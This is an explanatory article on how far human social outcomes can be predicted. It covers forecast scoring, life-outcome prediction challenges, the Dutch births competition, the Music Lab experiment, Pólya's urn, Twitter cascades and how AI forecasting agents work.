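# Predicting human social outcomes: its limits, and the role of experiment for AI forecasting agents

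## What does it mean to predict a social outcome, and how is a forecast judged?

Social prediction means trying to say in advance what people, groups or whole societies will do, or what will happen to them because of what people do. These social outcomes include a pupil's grades, a divorce, an election result, a birth rate or a riot. Demographers, economists, insurers and intelligence analysts have long made such forecasts, and AI systems built on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) now make them too. Researchers disagree about how accurate any of these forecasts can become. *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) describes a literature in which some researchers claim to predict box-office takings, epidemics and political conflicts, while others hold that expert predictions do no better than chance. Part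 of this disagreement is about facts, but a good part arises because people use the word "prediction" for several different tasks and score them by different rules.

### Four tasks under one name

Many predictions are about what will happen to a single person. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of doctors predicting how a patient will fare, landlords predicting whether a tenant will pay, and judges predicting whether someone under arrest will turn up for trial. The paper defines such a task by what the forecaster knows about the person, which outcome is to be predicted, and which past cases are available to learn from. The forecaster's data can't include what happens between the last measurement and the outcome.

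To predict a one-off event that involves many people, such as an election or the outbreak of a war, forecasters turn it into a question with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. For example, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) quotes a question from a standard test for AI forecasters that asks whether people will widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over a billion dollars in a G20 country before 2025. Since the event cannot be rerun, its result is only weak evidence of whether 5% or 15% was the better forecast, and judging that requires results from many such questions.

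Aggregates, such as a birth rate, are often easier to predict than individual outcomes, because individual accidents cancel out. If 10,000 people each had an independent 30% chance of moving house next year, the number of movers would fall between about 2,910 and 3,090 with 95% probability, even though nobody could say which people would move. Lundberg and colleagues make the same point about research on groups, where a mean can be well known although the members vary widely. But accidents cancel out this way only if they are independent. A recession pushes everyone the same way at once, which makes the total about as hard to predict as the recession.

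A forecast can also predict the effect of an intervention, which is an action that changes something, such as sending people a text message reminding them to vote. The treatment effect is the difference between turnout with the message and turnout without it. Each person either gets the message or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed for them. A forecaster may predict turnout very well and still have no idea what the message would do, because observing who votes doesn't by itself show how the message would change turnout.

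Difficulty also varies greatly within each of these tasks. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017), in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were in their most-visited location 70% of the time, which makes their location relatively easy to predict. They put shocks like the 2008 financial crisis at the difficult extreme. Elections, share prices and film revenues lie somewhere between, and their difficulty depends on exactly what is being predicted. For example, a film's revenue is much easier to predict a week ahead than a year ahead.

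### What a forecasting agent does

A forecasting agent is an AI system that gathers information by itself and states probabilities for future events. It may also act on those probabilities. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop. The agent starts with a question and the information available at that moment. The language model picks an action, such as a web search, a calculation or a call to a statistical model, reads the result, updates its notes and picks the next action. When it stops, it turns the notes into a forecast. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, and a model that answers at once without looking anything up has the least. Xu and colleagues caution that taking more steps lets a system adapt but does not by itself show that the system forecasts better.

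Alur and colleagues, who built their system at the investment firm Bridgewater, found that a single run of the loop is unreliable. It might miss key news, use the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past), or give an odd result because language models' output is partly random. So they start several agents, each of which searches independently and writes its own forecast with reasons. The plain average of these drafts was hard to beat. When a language model read all the drafts and combined them into one estimate, the result was worse than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor agent with a narrower job worked better. It looks for points on which the drafts disagree, runs extra searches to settle them, and only then gives a probability. Finally, a statistical correction called Platt scaling adjusts that probability along an S-shaped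 curve, in this case away from 50%, because the raw drafts were too close to 50%.

The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) combines drafts more simply. To forecast whether an announced company merger will go through, it tells the model to start from historical completion rates, samples five forecasts and takes the median. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) objects that agents that search for evidence often pile it up, balance it in a story and attach a number without deriving it. Its alternative computes a base probability from an explicit model, then adjusts for the circumstances of the case. *LEAP* (2026) has the language model assess each item of evidence separately. All of these systems produce a number between 0 and 1, and the scoring does not depend on how they reached it.

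### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist who proposed it for weather forecasts, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Write 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, subtract the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors for both answers, rain and no rain, and so runs to 2; halving it gives the modern figure.)

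Suppose, for illustration, that an event has a true chance of 0.7. A forecaster who states probability p will score (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it does not, and can therefore expect

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)².

Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who says 0.7 expects a score of 0.21, which is 0.7 × 0.3. No forecaster who knows only the chance can expect a lower score. A forecaster who says 0.9 expects 0.25, and the extra 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 overestimate. Saying 0.5 also gives 0.25, because it is too low by the same amount. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) gives the general rule that saying p when the true chance is q adds (p − q)² to the expected score. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, which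 is what statisticians mean when they call the score "proper". Brier remarked that people who forecast only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, will not improve their scores by doing so.

They may appear to beat it for a long time, though. In the example the event happens seven times in ten, and each time it does, the forecaster who said 0.9 gets a better score than the one who said 0.7 (0.01 against 0.09). In the other three cases the forecaster who said 0.9 gets the worse score (0.81 against 0.49). It takes about 85 independent events for the expected gap to reach two standard errors, the customary threshold for ruling out chance, and few people keep a record that long on questions of one kind.

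Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of events given 70%, about 70% happen. It is cheap to come by. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding about an umbrella. That forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. Siegert sets out how the Brier score splits exactly into these parts, a result that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

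Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the events.

Another invented case shows why the split is useful. Half the events on a long list happen. A forecaster gives 90% to each event in one half of the list and 10% to each event in the other, but the actual frequencies are 70% and 30%. Miscalibration is 0.04, resolution is 0.04 and uncertainty is 0.25, so the score is 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25, the same as for someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time. The forecaster could tell which half was more likely to happen, but overconfidence cancelled the benefit to the score.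 Changing the 90% forecasts to 70% and the 10% forecasts to 30% lowers the score to 0.21. The forecast verification specialists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistics can correct calibration afterwards but cannot supply resolution. The correction requires a record of past forecasts and new questions that resemble the old ones.

Skill is how much better a forecast scores than a simple baseline, usually calculated as one minus the forecast's score divided by the baseline's. In an example from Brier's paper, it rained on three of the ten occasions forecast. The forecasters scored 0.095 in modern units, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. Their skill was therefore about 0.55, meaning that their error was about 55% lower than the baseline's.

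Such a figure depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Siegert warns that the long-run average is often a poor baseline when a series has a trend or tends to repeat itself. In his data on 27 European summers, temperature forecasts had about 37% less error than the long-run average, but only about 23% less than a forecast based on the previous summer. The same problem arises with social outcomes. Countries at peace this year are mostly at peace next year, so beating a coin toss shows almost no skill at forecasting war.

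### Scoring a quantity, and dividing up the error

For quantities such as grades or incomes, the usual measure is R², which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's mean squared error to the error from predicting the average for everybody. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average. Researchers compute R² on held-out data, cases the model did not see in training, because a flexible model can largely memorise the cases it did see. On held-out data, R² is often negative. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) reports a median R² of 0.03, with 31% of the outcomes at zero or below.

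Why would a forecast be so poor? Lundberg and colleagues divide the possible reasons into two. Put together all the people who look identical in the data. The best prediction for any one of them is the true mean of that group, and from this it follows that

expected squared error = average variance within groups + average squared gap between the prediction and the group's true mean.

The variance within groups is the irreducible error, which arises because people with the same recorded characteristics have different outcomes. The gap between the prediction and the true mean is the learning error, which comes from too few cases or a badly chosen model. In the example of the 0.7 event, the irreducible error is 0.21 and the learning error is 0.04.

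More cases reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. More facts about each person can reduce the irreducible error, but they also divide the population into smaller groups whose means are harder to learn, so the total error may rise. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model of sharing on Twitter that better calibration could hardly have helped, because it was already almost perfectly right on average (R² of about 0.98 between average predicted and actual sizes). It still accounted for only about a third of the variance among individual posts.

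How much error is irreducible depends on the information available to the forecaster. For example, the earlier event with a chance of 0.7 might combine two situations, with a chance of 0.9 in two thirds of cases and 0.3 in the remaining third. Forecasters would expect a Brier score of 0.21 if they could not tell the situations apart and 0.13 if they could. A task's predictive ceiling is the best score that any forecaster could reach with the information allowed, so allowing new information can change it.

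In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) use "aleatoric" only for randomness that would remain even with perfect measurement and a perfect model. They class all other error as "epistemic", meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. Even the aleatoric part depends on the question. It is easier to predict whether somebody will have a child than when, and easier to predict a person's vote at the next election than their vote three elections from now. Yan and Rahal argue that a bad score today does not prove that an outcome is unpredictable, because nobody can tell when all epistemic error has been eliminated.

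That seems right, but it gives only limited reason for optimism. Data that nobody has collected cannot improve a forecast due this afternoon, and some of the missing information does not exist yet. For example, no data set this autumn can include an illness that begins next spring. Xu and colleagues therefore define a forecast by the information available strictly before the moment of decision, and the accuracy possible with that information is the limit that matters to anyone who has to act on the forecast.

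### One data set, opposite verdicts

Hofman and colleagues showed how much the judgment of a forecast depends on the researcher's choices by holding nearly everything else fixed. They took all Twitter posts from February 2015 that linked to the hundred most popular websites, and used a single simple model that predicts a post's spread from the average spread of its author's earlier posts. Then they varied decisions that any researcher has to make: whether to predict the size of the cascade (the chain of re-shares) or only whether it passes some threshold, which unpopular posts to drop from the data, and which measure to report in the abstract.

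One researcher could report AUC on part of the data and call the predictions "extremely accurate", while another could report R² on all of it and conclude that 60% of the variance remains unexplained. Both choices are defensible. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random success above a random failure. It measures only order, so a model can score well while badly misjudging the size of posts. Plain accuracy can be even more misleading. Suppose one post in a thousand goes viral; a model that always predicts a post won't go viral is right 99.9% of the time. Martin and colleagues found a similar problem in a published study, whose "high accuracy" referred only to predicting whether a threshold would be passed, a task on which a naive baseline also did extremely well.

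A headline can also leave out when the forecast was made. Some studies watch a cascade for a while and then predict whether it will keep growing. Hofman and colleagues call this "peeking", and it yields much better scores than an ex ante forecast, one made before the cascade begins. But peeking detects a success that is already under way, so it can't help a film studio decide what to make. An agent that gives 97% to an election result on the eve of the vote, with the final polls available, similarly benefits from late information, and its score should not be averaged with those of forecasts made a year earlier.

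Even a properly measured score does not show why a forecast did well or badly. Hofman and colleagues imagine a "skill world", where success depends almost wholly on intrinsic quality, and a "luck world", where quality hardly matters. Both can produce the familiar pattern of a few enormous hits and many flops. In skill world, a forecaster who could measure quality would be nearly always right, while in luck world even the best possible forecaster would do no better than predicting the average for every item. Where a real market lies between the two is an open problem, except in some special cases.

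To address the problems that researchers can control, the three authors propose that researchers agree on the task, the measure and a strong baseline; let an independent party score the entries on shared data; report every choice along with several measures; and register predictions publicly in advance. Forecasting tournaments on world events meet several of these conditions because the organisers fix the question, the deadline and the scoring rule before anyone knows the answer.

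## How well can the course of a single life be predicted?

In 2017 sociologists at Princeton University ran an open competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, to find out how accurately anyone could predict what would become of several thousand American children and their families (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). Researchers had followed the children since their birth around 2000, interviewing parents, teachers and eventually the children, and visiting homes to test and measure the children. Each team received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, all recorded by the time the child was about nine. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes from age 15: the child's grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), eviction, material hardship, and whether the child's main carer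 had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning, but no entry was very accurate. Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, report that the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. Because R² compares squared errors, even an R² of 0.19 means that the typical error was still 90% as large as it would have been from predicting the average grade for every child.

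The best entries also barely beat a much simpler model, a standard regression that predicted the outcome from a weighted sum of four variables. An expert chose the variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age nine. Many teams did worse than this model.

Although the teams worked in very different ways, for every outcome even the two least similar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The size of an error depended mostly on the family and only weakly on the method. All the teams did badly on some children with unusually high or low grades, and on families who went through an eviction. One would expect this if the data held little information about the outcomes, since any sensible method would then predict values near the average and miss whoever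 ended up far from it. A real forecast would have been harder, because it could not have used the age-15 results of other families in the same survey, as the teams did.

### From six outcomes to 484

The organisers might have picked six unusually difficult outcomes. To check, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from honours courses and breakfast habits to household income (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*). They had over 15,000 features (input variables) from the first nine years, and they automated the search for a good model, trying up to 15,160 for each outcome. Each model combined one of two ways of rescaling the data, one of ten ways of selecting up to 50 features and one of 17 model types, most of which they tried with dozens of settings.

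With so many candidates, some will do well on any given test by luck. Choosing the winner on the same data used to score it therefore makes the score too high. Cantrell and colleagues avoided this with nested cross-validation. They split the families into five parts and set one part aside. They then split the remaining families into five parts again and used only these families to choose the winning model. Then they scored that model on the part they had set aside. They did this five times, setting aside a different part each time, so that every family was used once for testing.

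The median R² of 0.03 in the previous section comes from this study. Some outcomes were much more predictable, and the median R² among the most predictable tenth was 0.35. Eight of the ten most predictable outcomes concern the child's body. The table lists some of these ten, with the R² that Cantrell and colleagues obtained from the winning model and from a regression on one automatically chosen feature.

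| Outcome at age 15 | Winning model | One feature |
|---|---|---|
| Carer married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Darkness of skin colour | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Weight | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |

For most of these outcomes, the thousands of models improved little on the single feature. Across all 484, the median gain in R² was 0.01, and for 31% of them the single feature did better than the winning model. The gain was larger for height, where the single feature was the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age nine by hand, the two features together matched the winning model.

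Some kinds of outcome were easier to predict than others. The median R² was 0.11 for outcomes about a parent alone and 0.02 for those about the child alone. Scales that combine several answers, such as an 11-item measure of material hardship, had a median of 0.06, against 0.02 for other outcomes, presumably because random errors in single answers partly cancel out. But the R² values of these groups overlap a great deal, and what an outcome is about is a poor guide to how predictable it will be.

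These figures may change, because they come from only half of the sample (2,121 families). The researchers have reserved the other half for a single run after peer review. Their automated procedure seems to have predicted about as well as the best Challenge entries, since the Challenge's best score lies within their margin of error for all five outcomes that the two studies share. However, they used only standard methods and have not tried newer models pretrained on many other tables of data. They also predicted six years ahead, whereas social services often need forecasts for the next few weeks or months, which are probably easier. Their test was easier than actual use in one respect, because the families used for training and testing were the same age at the same time, while a model in use has to make predictions for a later generation.

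### Births in the Netherlands

Both American studies trained their models on at most about 2,000 families, so a larger sample might have given better predictions. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 competition that used a much larger sample in its second phase. Teams predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–2023, using data up to the end of 2020. In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams used a panel survey with more than 30,000 variables, but the training set included only 987 people whose outcome was known. In the second phase, twelve teams trained their models on government register data for about four million people, covering incomes, jobs, education, addresses, and ties to relatives, neighbours and colleagues.

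Only 15% of the people in the registers had a child in those three years, which makes plain accuracy misleading, as it was for viral posts. The organisers therefore used a score called F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score combines precision and recall. It is 1 for perfect predictions and low if either rate is low. The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76. The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59. Both models were ensembles of decision trees, an established method.

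A model that used only people's stated intentions (whether they expected to have a child and how soon) scored 0.64 on the survey data, and only 38% of the survey entries beat it. The winning model used 86 variables, and its score fell from 0.76 to 0.65 when the organisers removed the questions about intentions. Another team's model, which used every available variable from 2017 to 2020, fell further, from 0.71 to 0.54, so the many other variables could not make up for the missing answers.

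Sivak and colleagues also report a baseline of basic demographic facts, such as age and partnership, which scored 0.25 on the survey and 0.19 on the registers. The winners' threefold lead over this baseline is misleading, because the baseline predicted a birth only where it put the chance above 50%, which few people reach, while several teams had tuned their cut-off to raise F1. Predicting a birth for every person in the registers would give 0.26. The intentions baseline used the same fixed cut-off, so its 0.64 may also be a little low.

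The survey and register scores are not directly comparable either, because births were more common in the survey sample (22%), which raises F1. It is fairer to compare the models' predictions for the same people. On the people set aside from the survey, the register model had a mean squared error of 0.12, against 0.09 for the survey model. Four million register records therefore did not make up for the lack of survey answers, although part of the survey model's advantage may come from learning from the same panel.

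Data on more people would probably not have helped. When the organisers retrained the winning models on samples of increasing size, the register model improved little beyond about 100,000 people and the survey model little beyond about 1,000, although they could test the survey model only up to 1,688. A small sample did hurt the register model, which scored only 0.50 with a training set the size of the survey's. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model helped somewhat, raising its score from 0.63 to 0.68 among the people for whom both were available.

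### How much of a birth is chance?

Some of the errors were unavoidable, because couples who want a child take different lengths of time to conceive, and some never do. Sivak and colleagues estimated how much error this causes by simulating a population in which having a child depends only on age, partnership, intention and chance.

The simulation draws its artificial population at random, with repeats, from 1,231 women in the survey whose age, partnership and intentions were known. Every woman in it who has a partner and wants a child within three years starts trying at once and keeps trying. Each of these women has a monthly chance of conceiving, drawn at random from the range found in medical studies. This chance declines with age until she becomes sterile, at an age that is also random. The simulation then determines at random when each woman conceives and whether the pregnancy ends in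 a live birth.

Suppose a woman has a steady 5% chance of conceiving each month. To have a child within three years, she must conceive in roughly the first 27 months, and the probability that she does not is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. Another woman with the same recorded characteristics may conceive in the first month, and a forecaster who sees only those characteristics cannot tell the two women apart.

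In the simulation, people without a partner have no children, and couples who do not want a child have one only if their contraception fails, which happens at random. If such failures account for a share *s* of all births, there are *s*/(1 − *s*) of them for every planned birth. Nobody knows the true share. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but many of these may have causes other than failed contraception, so the researchers tried values of *s* from 1% to 17%.

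Finally, Sivak and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to part of the artificial population, using age, partnership and intention, and scored its predictions for the rest. Only these three factors and chance affect births in the simulation, so the remaining errors must come from chance. For a population the size of the survey, F1 was 0.94 when contraceptive failure caused 1% of births and 0.86 when it caused 17%. For a population the size of the registers, the scores were 0.96 and 0.88. They treat these scores as estimates of the predictive ceiling.

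The best survey model fell 0.24 short of a perfect score. On these estimates, chance in conception and pregnancy explains 0.06 to 0.14 of that, which leaves the model 0.10 to 0.18 below the ceiling. Better data and methods might close some of this gap, but probably not all of it. Real couples separate, disagree, change their minds and put off trying, often because of events that nobody could have foreseen. The simulation leaves all of this out, so the true ceiling is probably lower. It could also be higher, because some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as luck may have genetic or environmental causes that doctors could one day measure. The estimate of the gap is also rough, because the survey test covered only 395 people. The best model's 95% confidence interval, 0.68 to 0.83, overlaps the interval for the lower ceiling, which starts at 0.81.

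The gap is much larger for the registers, between 0.29 and 0.37. But the simulated forecaster has data on everyone's intentions, which the registers lack because officials don't ask about them. The ceiling for a forecast from the registers alone is therefore probably well below 0.88, and part of the gap reflects this missing information.

### What the families said

These statistics measure the size of the errors but don't show what happened in the children's lives. To find out, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the American families. They favoured children whose grades at 15 were much better or much worse than the Challenge's most accurate model had predicted. Two researchers took part in each interview, and the one who led it did not know the child's grades.

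Some errors arose from events after the last measurement at age nine. A girl whom the researchers call Bella had a stable early childhood. Then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Salganik and Edin give her predicted grade average as 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4, and her actual one as 1.50. In another case, the event was trivial. Charles, who attended school online, moved from the dining room to the basement for one term and played video games there. The survey happened to record his grades for that term, and he reported an average of 1.75 against a prediction of 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother brought him back upstairs.

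In other cases the relevant facts already existed, but the survey had not recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, which would normally suggest trouble at school. But an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents rebuilt their basement so that she and her mother could live there. The model predicted a GPA of 3.04, and she reported 3.75. Hennessey was asked at age nine how close she felt to her mother, and chose the lowest answer, "not very close". That answer did not show that the two fought physically and that her mother sometimes threw her out. The model treated her like every other child who gave the same answer and predicted 2.71, but she reported 1.25.

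The interviewers did not find a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Different things had mattered in different families, and adding a variable for each makes a model harder to estimate. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no answers, they would allow 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of variables to interact, the model would still have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from about 2,000 children.

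These are explanations after the fact, and other children lose a parent without failing at school. Forty families, chosen largely because the model had been wrong about them, cannot show how often such events matter or how much of the total error each source causes. Some later events can also be partly predicted. A father's medical records, for example, might show that he is likely to die, and a forecast could then take some account of that. The interviews still help explain why so many different methods failed on the same families.

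### The optimistic case: life2vec

Those who expect much better predictions often point to life2vec, which Savcisens and colleagues presented in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024). They turned Danish register entries into sequences of symbols, trained a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) on them, and used it to predict outcomes as different as early death and aspects of personality. Yan and Rahal count this work among the new approaches that "begin to allow high accuracy". It showed that a single model can learn from the order of events in a life and be used for several prediction tasks. But a model can outperform other models and still leave most of the error, so this result does not show that the course of a life is predictable in general.

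The Dutch competition allowed a direct comparison of methods on one outcome. A life2vec model using the Dutch registers reached an F1 of 0.57, slightly below the decision trees' 0.59. A large language model trained on the same kind of records, rewritten as text, also scored 0.57. These results are respectable, since the two models came second and third among the register entries without hand-built input variables. But they provide no evidence that a more sophisticated model could find a pattern in the registers that older methods had missed.

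The language model had only eight billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and the teams had to work inside a secure system with restricted computing time, so a much larger model might do better. But the learning curves were flat and very different methods agreed closely, which suggests that the main constraint was the information in the records. An AI forecasting agent given the same registers would face the same constraint, and might gain more from asking people about their plans.

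### From "not predicted" to "not predictable"

The magazine Nautilus, reporting on the interviews with the 40 families, wrote of a "fundamental limit" on our ability to predict lives. Many people had failed at the Challenge's prediction task, and from this Salganik and colleagues had drawn the more cautious conclusion that prediction has practical limits in some settings.

Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can tell when no avoidable error remains in a prediction. They criticize Lundberg and colleagues for asking why some life outcomes are difficult to predict without adding that the difficulty depends on what researchers can currently measure. They suggest that life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict. They also worry that officials who come to believe that lives are unpredictable may give up on using predictions to prevent harm.

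Part of this disagreement is about the word "irreducible", which Lundberg and colleagues apply to error only for a fixed set of variables. They don't claim that Lola's grades would have surprised someone who knew about her neighbour. The real disagreement is about how predictable outcomes will usually be. Lundberg and colleagues expect low predictability to be the norm for forecasts from long-running surveys, except where the horizon is very short or an outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value. The results for height, weight and income, published two years later, fit that exception well.

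*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) sets out what such evidence can support. A score on held-out data indicates how well these models would do on new cases of the same kind. To conclude that an outcome is unpredictable, one also has to rule out other explanations for the low score, such as too small a sample or important facts that nobody recorded. Poor technique is an unlikely explanation for the Challenge's low scores, because 160 teams tried, but a small sample or missing facts could still explain them. The Dutch study makes sample size an unlikely explanation, at least for births and the methods tried. It cannot rule out missing facts, because it had no genetic data and the organisers withheld the most sensitive medical records.

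Showing how chance enters an outcome is a stronger argument for a limit than pointing to failed predictions. The simulation of births is one example. N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, an article in a demographers' online magazine, describes another. In 1988 the demographer James Vaupel calculated that even if people inherited their whole mortality risk from their parents, this risk would explain only 2–5% of the variance in their lifespans. Two people with the same risk can die decades apart. Yan and Rahal's objection also applies to such calculations, because what a model treats as chance may have measurable causes. Sivak and colleagues accept this, but reply that predicting a conception would require data on single menstrual cycles and on events inside cells, which nobody is likely to have for a whole population. They therefore call this variation "likely irreducible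 in practice".

With the surveys and registers that these researchers used, and the methods they tried, predictions of individual lives several years ahead have ranged from useless to moderately accurate, and much of the accuracy has come from simple facts such as a person's earlier situation or stated plans. These results support a tentative claim about "current data and technology", which Yan and Rahal allow, but not the claim that there is a fundamental limit. If, as they argue, nobody can know where the limit lies, then nobody can promise that it is far away either. Further competitions could at least show whether accuracy is improving. The Dutch registers are continuously updated, so researchers can set the same task for each new cohort and compare the scores.

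## Why are hits, cascades and other collective outcomes hard to predict?

Hit songs, viral photos and wars are hard to predict when people see what others have chosen and lean towards it, because an early accident then changes later choices, which change still later ones. A song that happens to get a few extra listeners on its first day looks slightly more popular on the second, attracts more listeners for that reason, and may end the year far ahead of an equally good song. Researchers call this process cumulative advantage. Without it, individual accidents would tend to cancel out in a large group, and collective outcomes might be easier to predict than single lives.

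Nobody can normally check whether a hit would become a hit again, because history runs only once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by creating several histories at once.

### The Music Lab experiment

On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 visitors, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. The site randomly assigned what each visitor saw. One in five saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own "world" had downloaded each song. There were eight of these worlds, with about 700 people in each, and every song started with zero downloads in each world.

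The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a grid, in random order, and visitors in the eight worlds also saw download counts. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top for visitors in the eight worlds, which made popularity much harder to overlook.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability by comparing each song's market share in every pair of worlds and averaging the differences. Even groups that choose independently will differ a little by chance, so the researchers estimated the size of such differences by splitting the visitors who saw no download counts into random halves 1,000 times.

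In both runs, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and songs' market shares differed more between worlds than between the random halves. Both effects were larger in the second run. Quality still mattered, if it is measured by a song's popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' market shares also varied the most between worlds.

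The comparison between the two runs is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each, because participants were not randomly assigned to a run. Women and girls made up 36% of visitors in the first run and 74% in the second. Some of the larger effect in the second run may also come from people clicking on whatever is at the top of a list. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, with their advertising, critics and media attention. They suggest that experts fail to pick hits because the public has no settled preference for them to discover beforehand. Afterwards, people who have influenced one another seem to agree about what is good, so the hit looks as if it had been predictable.

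Inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable by the end of each run, so more visitors would probably not have made the worlds more alike. A simple mathematical model shows how early differences can become permanent.

### Pólya's urn

The model is called Pólya's urn, after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process. Each draw stands for a customer who copies a randomly chosen earlier customer, and the share of red balls stands for the market share of one of two equally good songs. The first draw moves red's share from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, while the thousandth changes it by less than 0.001.

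After three draws, the chance of having drawn red, red and black in that order is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The order red, black, red gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and so does black, red, red. Two reds in three draws therefore have a total probability of 1/4. Three reds have the probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is again 1/4, and by symmetry the same is true of one red and of none. In general, any particular order of *k* reds in *n* draws has the probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders, so

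probability of *k* reds in *n* draws = 1/(*n* + 1), whatever *k* is.

Every final share is therefore equally likely, and the standard deviation is 1/√12, or about 0.29. A forecaster who knows exactly what is in the urn and how it works can do no better than predict 0.5 and admit that the answer could be anything. (In physical chaos, by contrast, perfect knowledge of the start would in principle be enough.)

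Watching the start of such a process can improve a forecast more than knowing everything about its ingredients. Suppose the forecaster watches the first 100 draws, and 60 of them are red. The urn then contains 61 red balls out of 102, a share of 0.6. The standard deviation of the final share is now only 0.05, so it will almost certainly lie between 0.45 and 0.75. Much of this improvement comes early. After *n* draws, the expected squared error is on average 2/(*n* + 2) of what it was at the start, so watching eight draws removes an average of 80% of it.

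The urn exaggerates the effect of early draws, because all its customers copy and neither colour is better. Suppose that one customer in ten ignores the others and follows personal taste. Red's share will then eventually settle at the level that taste alone would produce, whatever happened early on. But it settles so slowly that if red is above that level after 100 draws, on average 40% of the gap will remain after a million.

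### How much of a cascade is luck?

Martin and colleagues turn the contrast between a skill world and a luck world into a simple model:

success = f(quality) + luck.

"Quality" here covers everything fixed in advance that helps an item succeed, and f gives the average success of items of a given quality. Even a forecaster who knew both exactly would miss the luck, so the predictive ceiling for R² before a cascade starts is

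1 − (average variance among items of equal quality ÷ total variance).

To see how close a real forecaster could get to this ceiling, the researchers used 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week.

Information about the content, such as its subject and source website, was almost useless for prediction. R² stayed below 0.05 even when the model also included how widely people had shared the same link before. Basic facts about the person posting, such as their number of followers, raised R² to nearly 0.2. When Martin and colleagues added the average success of that person's earlier posts, R² reached 0.42, or 0.48 on the posts for which they had every kind of information. Adding all their other data made no appreciable difference.

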